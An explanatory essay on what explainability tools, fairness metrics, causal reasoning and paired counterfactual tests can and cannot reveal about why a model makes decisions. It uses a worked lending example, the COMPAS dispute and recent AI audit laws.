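# How far explainability and bias detection reveal the causes behind a model's outputs

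## What it means to ask why a model produced an output

Machine-learning models score loan applications, read medical scans and predict which defendants will reoffend. Each is a function that a computer has fitted to past examples, and many are too large, or too closely guarded by their owners, for anyone to trace how an input leads to an output. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to trace this process, or at least to say something useful about it. Researchers, journalists and regulators also compare how these systems treat different groups of people to look for bias, a systematic shift in decisions linked to an attribute such as ethnicity or sex. People use both kinds of work to learn why a system produced an output, but "why" covers several different questions, even in a very small case.

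### A lender with two neighbourhoods

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants. Each belongs to group A or group B and lives in the north or south of the same town.

| Group | Part of town | Applicants | Past repayment | Model's score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | North | 400 | 80% | 0.8 | Approve |
| A | South | 100 | 60% | 0.6 | Refuse |
| B | North | 200 | 80% | 0.8 | Approve |
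| B | South | 300 | 60% | 0.6 | Refuse |

The repayment column shows, for each group in each part of town, the share of earlier borrowers who repaid their loans. The model's only input is the applicant's part of town, not their group. Trained on those records, it scores northerners 0.8 and southerners 0.6, and the lender approves every applicant who scores above 0.7. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, but there is still more than one answer to why the lender refused a woman from group B who lives in the south.

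The applicant may want to know which facts about her affected the output. Her address did, since changing that entry from south to north raises the score from 0.6 to 0.8 and turns the refusal into an approval. Changing the entry for her group has no effect.

An engineer who asks the same question may want to know what computation the model ran. Knowing that the address affects the score does not answer this. One program could look up the score in a two-row table. Another could start from 0.72, the repayment rate for the whole town (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6), then add 0.08 for the north or subtract 0.12 for the south. Both programs return 0.8 for the north and 0.6 for the south, so nobody could tell them apart from their outputs.

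We can also ask how the model came to work this way. Its scores come from the training data. If earlier southern borrowers had repaid 75% of the time, the same training would have put her score above the cutoff. The cutoff of 0.7 was chosen by someone at the lender rather than learned from the data, and a cutoff of 0.55 would have approved everyone. Studying the model won't reveal why that person chose 0.7, because the reason lies in a meeting or a memo.

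A regulator would more likely ask why the groups fare differently, since 80% of group A get a loan and only 40% of group B. The rule gives applicants from the same part of town the same score, whichever group they belong to. The gap arises because 300 of the 500 applicants in B live in the south, compared with 100 of the 500 in A. Part of town is therefore a proxy for group, meaning an input that carries information about an attribute the model does not receive. Three quarters of southern applicants belong to B, compared with a third of northern ones. Deciding whether the gap is unfair requires a further judgement.

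The question of why southerners repay less often is about wages, rents and employers, not the model. Living in the south may itself make repayment harder, or another factor may affect both where people live and whether they repay. The table is consistent with either explanation.

Much of the confusion in XAI comes from failing to separate such questions. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, ask researchers to state what they are explaining (the model's prediction, the real quantity it predicts, or some element inside the model) and what they are using to explain it. For the lender, the score of 0.6 and the borrower's actual repayment are different things to explain, though people might call both "risk". Karimi (2026), in *Position*, sorts the questions into those about data, the model, and a single decision. In this scheme, "Why are most successful applicants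 male?" is a question about the data, while "How can I change my loan rejection?" is about the decision.

The right answer also depends on the comparison the questioner has in mind. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, why-questions are contrastive: people ask why one thing happened and not another. The same refusal can therefore have two correct explanations. If someone asks why the lender refused this woman and approved her cousin in the north, the answer is the address. If they ask why it refused her this year, when last year it approved anything above 0.5, the answer is the new cut-off.

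Freiesleben and König use "explanation" for the actual reasons behind a decision and "justification" for good reasons, which may have played no part in it. A letter citing the woman's short employment history could justify the refusal, but it would not explain it, because the model never received that history.

### Three families of tool

People who investigate a model mostly reach for one of three kinds of tool, which differ in what they need as raw material.

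| Family | What it takes in | What it returns | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc explanation | A trained model to query, and usually one case | A number for each input, a small change that would reverse the decision, or a written reason | Which inputs moved this output? |
| Interpretability | The model's own rule, or its internal parts | An account of the steps from input to output | What computation ran inside? |
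| Fairness audit | Many decisions, with each person's group and often what happened afterwards | Rates for each group and the gaps between them | Do the groups fare differently, and by how much? |

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an output produced after training, either by a separate procedure or by the model itself, when the model wasn't built to be readable. The handbook entry *Black Box Explanation vs Explanation by Design* says that developers usually train the opaque model as normal, to keep its accuracy, and then apply an explanation method to the model and the data. In its most common form, as Rudin describes it in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the explanation is a second model meant to reproduce most of the first one's behaviour.

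Interpretability means understanding how a model computes its outputs. One way to achieve it is to build a model that people can read. Rudin describes a list of three if-then rules that predicts re-arrest using only age and number of past crimes. The list is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that draws on more than 130 factors and that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The other way is to take an opaque model and study its parts. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three things a person might understand: the whole model at once, well enough to work through it by hand; each component on its own; or the training procedure. A person can easily work through Rudin's three rules by hand. Lipton warns, though, that no type of model is automatically interpretable. A rule list with thousands of entries may be harder to follow than a compact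 neural network.

A fairness audit measures whether a system's decisions or errors differ between groups. Outsiders can run one without access to the model because it needs only a record of what the system decided for whom, but this also limits what they can conclude. Suppose a lender's model approves applicants from the north and refuses those from the south. An investigator who knows the applicants' groups and the lender's decisions, but not the addresses, might sum up the model as "approve A, refuse B". That summary matches the real decision for 400 northerners in A and 300 southerners in B, or 700 cases in 1,000. It describes the trend fairly but misstates the rule, which doesn't use group.

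The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, with race among its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems not to be linear, and that it may not depend on race beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. A model fitted to another model's outputs can reproduce them while using different inputs. Rudin's objection is to inferring what the score computes from a gap between Black and white defendants, not to any measurement of the gap itself.

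None of the three families uses the information needed to answer the remaining questions. One needs the training records and the decisions people made while building the model to learn why it has these scores, and evidence about southerners to learn why they default.

### The quarrel over words

Researchers do not agree on the terms for explaining a model's output. In 2016 Lipton found that "interpretability" had "no formal technical meaning", although researchers routinely described their models as interpretable. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) list seventeen terms that researchers often use interchangeably, including "transparency", "intelligibility", "reason" and "cause". They also collect circular definitions such as "something is explainable when we can interpret it".

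Many authors who distinguish interpretability from explainability use the first for a model's internal workings and the second for its particular decisions. The white paper *Transparent AI* (2025) ties interpretability to how a model functions internally and explainability to why it made a given decision. The XAI Tutorials course page *Terminology* makes much the same distinction, with a warning that it is not universal. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) makes a similar distinction under other names, using "transparency" for how a model functions and "post-hoc interpretation" for how it behaves. Lipton also counts post-hoc explanations as a kind of interpretability. Rudin, by contrast, reserves the term for models that supply their own faithful explanations, and prefers to call the approximations that others present as explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends". Sokol and Flach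 define explainability as whatever leads a person to understanding, so the same decision tree could be explainable to an engineer but not to a borrower.

Practitioners also disagree about what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen specialists from companies and universities about models that process text. Seven treated the two words as interchangeable. Ten associated interpretability with understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, and ten associated explainability with explaining an output regardless of those workings. Fifteen people are too few to represent the profession, but the associations most of them made match the most common usage in writing. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds the terms used inconsistently.

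Because of this disagreement, a bank that buys an "interpretable" credit model might receive a rule it can read or an unreadable model with a bar chart for each applicant, and the seller could cite literature to support either use of the word. From here on, "interpretability" means understanding how a model computes its outputs, either because it was designed to be readable or because someone has studied its parts. "Post-hoc explanation" means an account that a separate procedure, or the model itself, gives afterwards. "Explainability" appears only where a cited author uses it.

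### Seeing, doing and imagining

Sokol and Flach also argue that researchers use the word "cause" loosely and should keep it for findings that rest on a causal model. Understanding this argument requires three ideas from the study of cause and effect.

Two things are correlated when learning about one changes what to expect of the other. In the lender's town, learning that someone lives in the south lowers the expected chance of repayment from 72% to 60%. A confounder is a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlated even when neither causes the other. An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. This can give a different answer from observing people who already have that value.

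*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses an invented drug to show how different a correlation and a causal effect can be. Of every 1,000 patients, 250 have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistance usually causes high blood pressure, and doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, so 215 of the 290 who take it are resistant. The drug saves every resistant patient and kills all the others. An analyst who had only the hospital's records would see that 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated patients, and might well recommend the drug for everyone. If everyone took it, only the 250 resistant patients (25%) would survive, compared with 40% if no one did. Treatment is strongly correlated with survival even though the drug lowers survival on average, because resistance influences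 both who gets the drug and who lives.

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. The bottom rung is association, or seeing, which concerns what one observation suggests about another. It is written P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x holds. The lender might ask how often applicants from the south repay. The second rung is intervention, or doing, written P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if someone makes x the case. The lender might ask how many southern applicants would repay if a housing programme moved them to the north. The top rung is counterfactuals, which involve imagining a particular case turning out otherwise. If a southern borrower defaulted, the lender might ask whether she would have repaid had she been living in the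 north.

Evidence from a lower rung of the ladder does not by itself settle a question on a higher one. Knowing that 80% of northerners repay is not enough to determine the repayment rate for southerners who move north. A housing experiment could estimate that rate on average, but not determine what one borrower who stayed in the south and defaulted would have done after moving. In the drug example, no trial can go back and treat the untreated patients who died. Only someone who knows the full mechanism, as the inventor of an example does, can work out that about 2% of them would have lived.

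Bareinboim and colleagues proved a precise version of the rule. If a causal system is drawn at random, using any smooth distribution, from all those with a given set of observable variables, the probability that its lower-rung facts fix all its higher-rung facts is zero. One of their examples illustrates the argument with two worlds, each governed by a pair of hidden coins. In the first world, one coin decides whether a patient takes a treatment and the other decides whether she recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In the second world, she takes the treatment when the coins match, and she recovers if the first coin lands heads. She also recovers if she takes the treatment when the first coin lands tails and the second lands heads, but this never happens while the coins decide who takes it. Records from the two worlds are identical, with half the patients recovering whether or not they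 were treated. If everyone were given the treatment, however, half would recover in the first world and three quarters in the second, so a lack of correlation doesn't prove a lack of effect.

The words "by itself" carry weight in the rule. Causal inference from records is possible, but it needs assumptions beyond those that suffice for describing correlations, as *Causal Inference* (2025) puts it. If the hospital had recorded resistance, an analyst could compare like with like. Treated patients survive in 100% of resistant cases and 0% of the rest; untreated patients survive in 70% and 30%. Weighting these by the shares of the two kinds of patient, a quarter and three quarters, gives 25% with the drug and 40% without it, which are exactly the results of the two policies. In Pearl's notation, with z for the confounder:

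P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The sum is correct only if z accounts for everything that influences both treatment and survival. Pearl points out that data on just these three variables can neither confirm nor refute that assumption. Its justification has to come from knowledge of the disease.

The ladder applies to models as well as patients. A fairness audit that finds a gap in approval rates has found an association between group and decision, which is on the bottom rung. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to research on the internals of language models, with the refusal of harmful requests as their example. If activity at some layer of the network predicts refusal, a researcher may say that the layer carries information about refusal. To say that the activity influences refusal, the researcher has to overwrite it and see the behaviour change. Even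 then, the result covers only the conditions tested, and a different mechanism might produce refusals under other conditions. Joshi and colleagues find that published work often makes claims from a higher rung than its evidence supports.

Models have one great advantage over patients for studying causes, because anyone with access can run them again. For a rule as simple as the lender's, even the counterfactual question is easy to answer. Changing "south" to "north" on the refused woman's application gives a score of 0.8. Because this changes only the form, it shows what the model would have done with a different entry, but not whether she would be more likely to repay if she moved house.

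What causes a model to report a disease can differ from what causes the disease. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article about AI in medicine, gives a clear example. Researchers tested a model that detects a type of brain cancer in scans, using a tool that finds which parts of an image are enough to produce the model's answer. For one scan, the model correctly reported cancer, but the tool traced that answer to the patient's eyeball, which had not caused the tumour. The difference is harder to see when a tool names low blood pressure as the main factor behind a sepsis warning. A doctor can easily take that as a finding about the patient's illness, but the tool has only identified a feature the model used.

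## Measuring whether outcomes differ between groups

The regulator in the lending example asked why group B fares worse than group A. Before anyone looks for reasons, a fairness audit has to establish that it does, by how much, and on which measure. The calculation is little more than division, but choosing which quantities to divide is hard because the same set of loans can look fair on one measure and unfair on another.

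### From decisions to rates

An auditor first chooses which groups to compare, which decision to count, and which later outcome shows whether the decision was right. For the lender, the groups are A and B, the decision is approval, and the outcome is repayment. These choices are easier to dispute in real cases. When ProPublica's reporters audited the COMPAS risk score, they took each defendant's race from the county sheriff's records. They counted any score above 4 out of 10 as "higher risk" and used a new arrest within two years as the outcome, according to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Critics later disputed the cutoff.

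The auditor then computes rates for each group. In the table below, repayers are applicants who would repay a loan if they got one, and defaulters are applicants who would not. Group A has 380 repayers (320 in the north and 60 in the south), and group B has 340 (160 in the north and 180 in the south).

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | approved ÷ all applicants | 400/500 = 80% | 200/500 = 40% |
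| True positive rate | approved repayers ÷ all repayers | 320/380 = 84% | 160/340 = 47% |
| False positive rate | approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 80/120 = 67% | 40/160 = 25% |
| Predictive value | approved repayers ÷ all approved | 320/400 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |

These measures require different amounts of information. An auditor can calculate the selection rate from a list of decisions, but calculating predictive value also requires knowing whether borrowers repaid. The true and false positive rates depend on whether refused applicants would have repaid, which a real lender never finds out because it didn't lend them the money. The table assumes that refused southerners would have repaid at the 60% rate of earlier southern borrowers. *P2NIA* (2025), a paper on auditing models from outside, describes access to true outcomes as a strong assumption.

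One threshold for such differences is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by American employment regulators. It says that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most favoured group. The lender's approval rates of 40% and 80% give a ratio of 0.5, well below that threshold. The result can depend on whether an auditor compares approvals or refusals. A lender that approved 98% of one group and 91% of another would pass with a ratio of 0.93, although it would refuse the second group 4.5 times as often.

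The auditor should also say how far chance could have moved the result. The standard error of a gap between two selection rates, s_A and s_B, in groups of n_A and n_B people, is

√( s_A(1 − s_A)/n_A + s_B(1 − s_B)/n_B )

With 500 applicants in each group, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either side of the measured 40-point gap, from 34 to 46 points. With the same approval rates but only ten applicants in each group, the range would be roughly 1 to 79 points, and the auditor could say very little about the size of the gap.

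The number of cases an audit needs depends partly on what the system returns. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), a simulated auditor drew cases one at a time to test whether the gap in selection rates between groups exceeded a set tolerance. For one model trained on American census survey data, the auditor needed an average of 2,349 cases when it saw only the decisions, and 708 when it saw the raw number behind each decision. An audit also needs more cases when the gap is close to the tolerance.

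An auditor can also compare the two groups within each part of town. The lender treats them alike there, so the 40-point gap disappears. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that any of these measures can be calculated within such subgroups. This is reasonable if address is an acceptable basis for lending, but otherwise it hides the disparity that the address rule produces.

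### Why the measures conflict

A banker could defend the lender by pointing to the last row of the table, which shows that approved applicants repay 80% of the time in both groups. A creditworthy applicant from B could object that 84% of creditworthy applicants in A get a loan, compared with 47% in B. Both are reading the table correctly, and in general no lending rule can satisfy them both.

Chouldechova's proof rests on a piece of bookkeeping. Let p be the share of a group who would repay (its base rate), v the predictive value, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. In a group of N people, the lender approves tpN repayers and f(1 − p)N defaulters. By the definition of predictive value, the defaulters divided by the repayers must equal (1 − v)/v. Rearranging gives

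f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

The base rate is 76% in A and 68% in B. The formula gives 3.17 × 0.25 × 0.84 = 0.67 for A and 2.125 × 0.25 × 0.47 = 0.25 for B, matching the table. If the lender keeps the predictive value at 80% in both groups and also makes t equal, then f is 0.79t in A and 0.53t in B. These are equal only when t is zero, which would mean refusing everyone who would repay. f could also be equal if the predictive value were 100%, because the lender would then approve no defaulters.

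The lender can still choose which measure to equalise. If it also approved 210 of the 300 southerners in B, the true positive rate there would rise to 84%, the same as in A. But only 70% of B's approved borrowers would repay, compared with 80% of A's, and the false positive rate in B would rise from 25% to 78%, above A's 67%. The lender would also have to use each applicant's group in its decisions, because it would still refuse every southerner in A.

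*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores, before anyone picks a cutoff, using three conditions. Calibration within groups requires that 80% of the people in each group who score 0.8 turn out positive (here, repay), and likewise for every other score. Balance for the positive class requires that repayers have the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class requires the same for defaulters. The lender's scores are calibrated but fail both balance conditions, because repayers average 0.77 in A and 0.69 in B, while defaulters average 0.73 in A and 0.65 in B.

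A few lines of algebra show why. If scores are calibrated, those in a group add up to its number of repayers. Let y be the average score of repayers and x that of defaulters. Then p = yp + x(1 − p), which rearranges to

x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

If the two groups share the same x and y, the left side is the same for both, so their base rates must be equal too. The exception is x = 0 and y = 1, where the fraction on the left is undefined and the scores predict perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues show that all three conditions can hold only in these two cases, equal base rates or perfect prediction, and that coming close to all three requires coming close to one of the two cases. The theorem applies whether a model or a loan officer assigns the scores. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up.

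### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, had this argument in public in 2016, before most people involved knew that a theorem applied to it. ProPublica had obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. Its reporters matched defendants to later criminal records by name and date of birth, and kept 7,214 people whom they could follow for two years. A "positive" prediction here is the unfavourable one, so a false positive is someone whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk and whom the police did not arrest again. The figures for Black and white defendants were as follows.

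| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: rearrested within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate: rated higher risk, among those not rearrested | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate: rated low risk, among those rearrested | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Predictive value: rearrested, among those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

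ProPublica focused on the two error rates and concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that the right test was predictive value, which was similar for both groups. Three other researchers responded separately, arguing for calibration and finding that COMPAS met that standard too.

Chouldechova showed that both sides were describing consequences of the same figures. Because 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were rearrested, any score with equal predictive value for both groups had to have unequal error rates. By her formula, if COMPAS had had the same predictive value (59%) and false negative rate (48%) for Black defendants as it had for white defendants, its false positive rate would still have been 38% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants.

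The imbalance can still do harm. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which a higher-risk rating adds a fixed amount to a sentence. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty then differs between groups by that amount multiplied by the gap in their false positive rates. If the rating added a year, Black defendants who were not rearrested would serve, on average, about two and a half months more than their white counterparts.

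The size of the imbalance could also have been changed. Equalising false positive rates while keeping predictive value equal would have raised the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 70%, a large loss of accuracy. But Chouldechova also found that tolerating even a small difference in predictive value would allow a wide range of error rates, and she suggests that this may sometimes be better. Choosing between these options requires a judgement about which mistakes matter most, which cannot be determined from the data.

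*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how the reporters had built their two-year dataset, which inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorted predictive value, which depends on the proportion of reoffenders in the sample. It had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among those who did. ProPublica's main finding relied on these two rates, so it still held, but the same error would have badly damaged an audit based on predictive value.

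### Different histories behind the same gap

A regulator who has measured the lender's 40-point gap still does not know what caused it. The model may be using a proxy, as the lender's does. Auditors often look for proxies by adjusting for other recorded facts. Among COMPAS defendants who were not rearrested, Chouldechova estimated that the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge lowered the figure to 1.72. Differences in those facts can account for part of the gap, but the rest could come from any other COMPAS input or from facts the dataset recorded badly. Submitting pairs of cases that differ in one attribute is a more direct test.

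The label, the recorded outcome that the model learned to predict, may be skewed. Suppose southerners actually repay 75% of the time, but the lender's southern office records a fifth of those repayments as defaults because they arrived late. The records will show a repayment rate of 60%, and the model will learn that rate. An auditor who uses the same records will get the figures in the first table, including the reassuring match in predictive value. With the true outcomes, the share of repayers who get loans would be 81% in A and 42% in B, a wider gap than the auditor found. A well-known case of a skewed label is the American health algorithm that used patients' costs as a proxy for their medical needs.

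ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS has the same weakness, because it used arrests to measure reoffending and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, the base rates will be wrong, and any comparison that relies on them may be wrong too.

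The gap may also reflect a real difference in repayment, for example if wages are lower in the south and more people there fall behind on their loans. A more accurate model would not close that gap. The lender could still accept more risk, and the town could try to raise wages, but the audit offers no guidance on either.

Finally, the model may have learned from too few cases. If the score of 0.6 came from ten southern borrowers, six of whom repaid, it would be weak evidence, because even in an area where 80% of people repay, about one in eight samples of ten would contain six or fewer repayers. This mistake is hard to correct because the lender refuses all southerners and so gets no new evidence about whether they repay.

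More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and approval rates alone don't show which are. An investigator has to test the model, find out how people made the records, study borrowers' lives or collect more data, depending on which explanation is in doubt.

### Auditing from outside

Outside auditors often lack the reliable figures assumed so far. *P2NIA* notes that they are unlikely to know what mix of people a system was trained on, and generally have to write their own test cases. If an auditor sent the lender equal numbers of northern and southern applications from each group, both groups would have a 50% approval rate and the gap would disappear. *Access Denied* (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage, under three levels of access: summary statistics only, individual records with the model's outputs, and individual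 records without access to the model. According to the study, current ways of sharing data may make even simple comparisons between groups unreliable.

Researchers disagree more about how much an auditor needs to see inside the model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish black-box access, where auditors can only submit inputs and read outputs, from white-box access to the model's internal workings. A third kind, "outside-the-box" access, includes training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. They also argue that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reach its decisions in a biased way.

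In the lending example, suppose instead that the lender approves 300 of A's 400 northerners, while in B it approves all 300 southerners and refuses all 200 northerners. Each group's approval rate is 60%, a perfect score under the four-fifths rule, yet the lender is refusing B's most reliable borrowers because they belong to B. An auditor who also knew applicants' addresses, or who could see that 80% of A's approved borrowers repaid and only 60% of B's, would catch this without seeing the model's internals. But with hundreds of inputs there are too many combinations to check, and an auditor who looks only where discrimination seems likely may miss it. Auditors can also plot how a model's output changes as one input varies, which doesn't require access to the model's internals either. *Model-agnostic auditing a lost cause?* (Hansen, 2023) argues that such methods have severe limitations for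 judging fairness, and questions relying on them where the stakes are high and the parties' interests conflict.

In more recent experiments, reported in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps between two groups, then trained neural networks as auditors to estimate each gap. With all but the smallest auditing networks, allowing more queries to each classifier (from a minimum of 4 up to 100) reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Giving the auditor access to internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. That makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to estimate it.

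Goyal and colleagues got a different answer in a second experiment, where a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the prediction while looking plausible. An auditor that saw only the predictions could do no better than guess which answers were honest, scoring 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect, however many queries it made. Revealing the model's raw scores and internal layers raised the average to nearly 0.7. The experiment used small classifiers with five inputs and invented data, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a commercial system, but the results help explain the disagreement. Outsiders can measure a gap well from honest outputs, but they need more access to check that the outputs are honest. They may also need it to find a biased rule that their test cases do not trigger.

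Even an auditor with full access to a model has to choose which harms to measure. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which proposes a way to audit language models with fewer queries, notes that a model can satisfy a fairness measure and still cause substantial harm that the measure does not capture. For example, a lender could approve two groups at equal rates but charge one far more interest.

### What the law asks for

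New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial products, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the city's Local Law 144. The law covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Employers must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates that they are using such a tool. The audit reports selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity, along with the ratios between them. In the lending example, it would report only the 0.5. The auditor does not have to find out whether the people turned away would have done the job well, so the audit need not contain any error rates. The three duties also do not set a minimum ratio that a tool must reach.

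Enforcement was weak for the first two years. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. It also reports that when the Comptroller's staff tested how the city's hotline handled complaints about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to the law firm's clients, reports that the department has more money and staff and advises companies to expect more aggressive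 enforcement.

The European Union's AI Act goes further than an annual calculation. It will give providers of "high-risk" systems, including those for hiring and for assessing individuals' credit, duties on risk management, data quality and human oversight. Those duties are not yet in force. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the European Parliament adopted amendments in June 2026 and that the resulting regulation moved the deadline for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, with a later group following in August 2028. The duties stay the same. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, a critic who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only gained time.

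On 14 May 2026, Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act, most of which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The 2024 act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and users to assess their systems' impact. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy group that opposes such rollbacks, lists both requirements among the provisions removed. Under the new law, companies must instead tell people when an automated system is involved in an important decision and, if the decision goes against someone, describe the system's role in it. People can correct wrong information about themselves and, in some cases, ask for a human to reconsider.

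Discrimination remains illegal under other laws, and the new act divides liability between a system's developer and its user according to fault. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* suggests that companies could therefore keep testing their systems anyway, to show that they took reasonable care. But the notices cannot replace an audit. A woman from B whom the lender refused might receive an accurate letter saying that her address lowered her score, but she would not learn from it that the lender approves 80% of one group and 40% of the other. Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, similarly concluded that post-hoc explanations are often useful under European non-discrimination law, but that regulators cannot rely on them alone to guarantee fair outcomes.

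## Changing one attribute to see whether the decision changes

Comparing approval rates shows that group B is approved less often, but not whether the lender considers the group. An auditor can test that directly by submitting the same application twice and changing only the group. If the decision changes, the group affected it. Social scientists developed this kind of experiment to study human employers, and it works for models with a few changes.

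### Résumés with different names

Researchers can rarely tell from records alone whether an employer discriminates, because two applicants who look alike to them may look different to the employer, who knows more about the applicants. In some early experiments, researchers therefore sent matched pairs of actors to job interviews. But two actors always differ in more than race, and actors who know a study's purpose may behave in ways that produce the result they expect.

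Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) avoided both problems in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* by sending paper résumés. In 2001 and 2002, they answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They used birth certificates to find distinctively white or African American first names, and dropped any that people in a street survey did not link to the expected race. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés. One of each kind, chosen at random, had a Black-sounding name.

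Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé also helped applicants with white-sounding names more, raising their callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8%. For Black-sounding names, the rate rose only from 6.2% to 6.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

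Each employer received four different résumés, so random assignment made the two sets alike only on average. A model that keeps no memory of earlier applications can be tested more strictly, using two versions of the same application that differ only in the attribute.

### Counting the flips

Suppose an auditor sends a language model 1,000 loan applications, each in one version that names group A and another that names group B.

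| | B version approved | B version refused |
|---|---|---|
| A version approved | 500 | 40 |
| A version refused | 15 | 445 |

The model approves 540 of the A versions and 515 of the B versions, so naming group A raises the approval rate by 2.5 percentage points. To judge whether this could be luck, the auditor can ignore the 945 pairs in which both versions got the same decision, because they give no hint of which group the model favours. That leaves 55 flips. If the group made no difference, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, and 27 or 28 of them would favour A. McNemar's test, published in 1947, measures how far the real split is from an even one. With b flips one way and c the other, the statistic is

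(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 15)² / 55 = 11.4

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about once in 20 tests and above 10.83 about once in 1,000, so luck is a poor explanation here (p < 0.001). Bertrand and Mullainathan made a similar comparison of how each employer treated white-sounding and Black-sounding names. The employer favoured the white-sounding names in 111 cases, the Black-sounding names in 46, and neither in 1,166, mostly because no applicant got a call. McNemar's formula gives (111 − 46)²/(111 + 46), or 26.9.

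Pairing makes the test much more sensitive because differences between applicants no longer add noise. If the auditor had sent 1,000 applications that named A and a different 1,000 that named B, and found the same approval rates, the standard error of the gap would have been 2.2 points and the 95% range about −2 to 7. With pairs, the standard error is 0.7 points and the range is 1 to 4.

However, the test measures only the net effect, so effects in opposite directions can cancel out. The lender in the earlier example approved 60% of each group, but took only northerners from A and only southerners from B. If an auditor swapped the group on all 1,000 applications, 450 pairs would favour A (three quarters of the 600 northerners) and 400 would favour B (all the southerners). McNemar's formula gives 50²/850, or 2.9, too small to rule out chance even though swapping the group changes the decision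 in 85% of cases.

Counting the flips separately for north and south would expose this lender. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, a single flip proves that the attribute can affect the decision. Language models often give different answers to the same input, so an auditor also needs to know how often the decision flips when the input stays the same.

### The proxy that passes

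The original lender, which decides by address alone, passes the paired test. Swapping the group on all 1,000 applications changes no decision, while swapping the address changes every one. Yet the lender approves 80% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B. A paired test detects direct use of an attribute but misses the use of a proxy, because the auditor holds the proxy fixed while changing the attribute.

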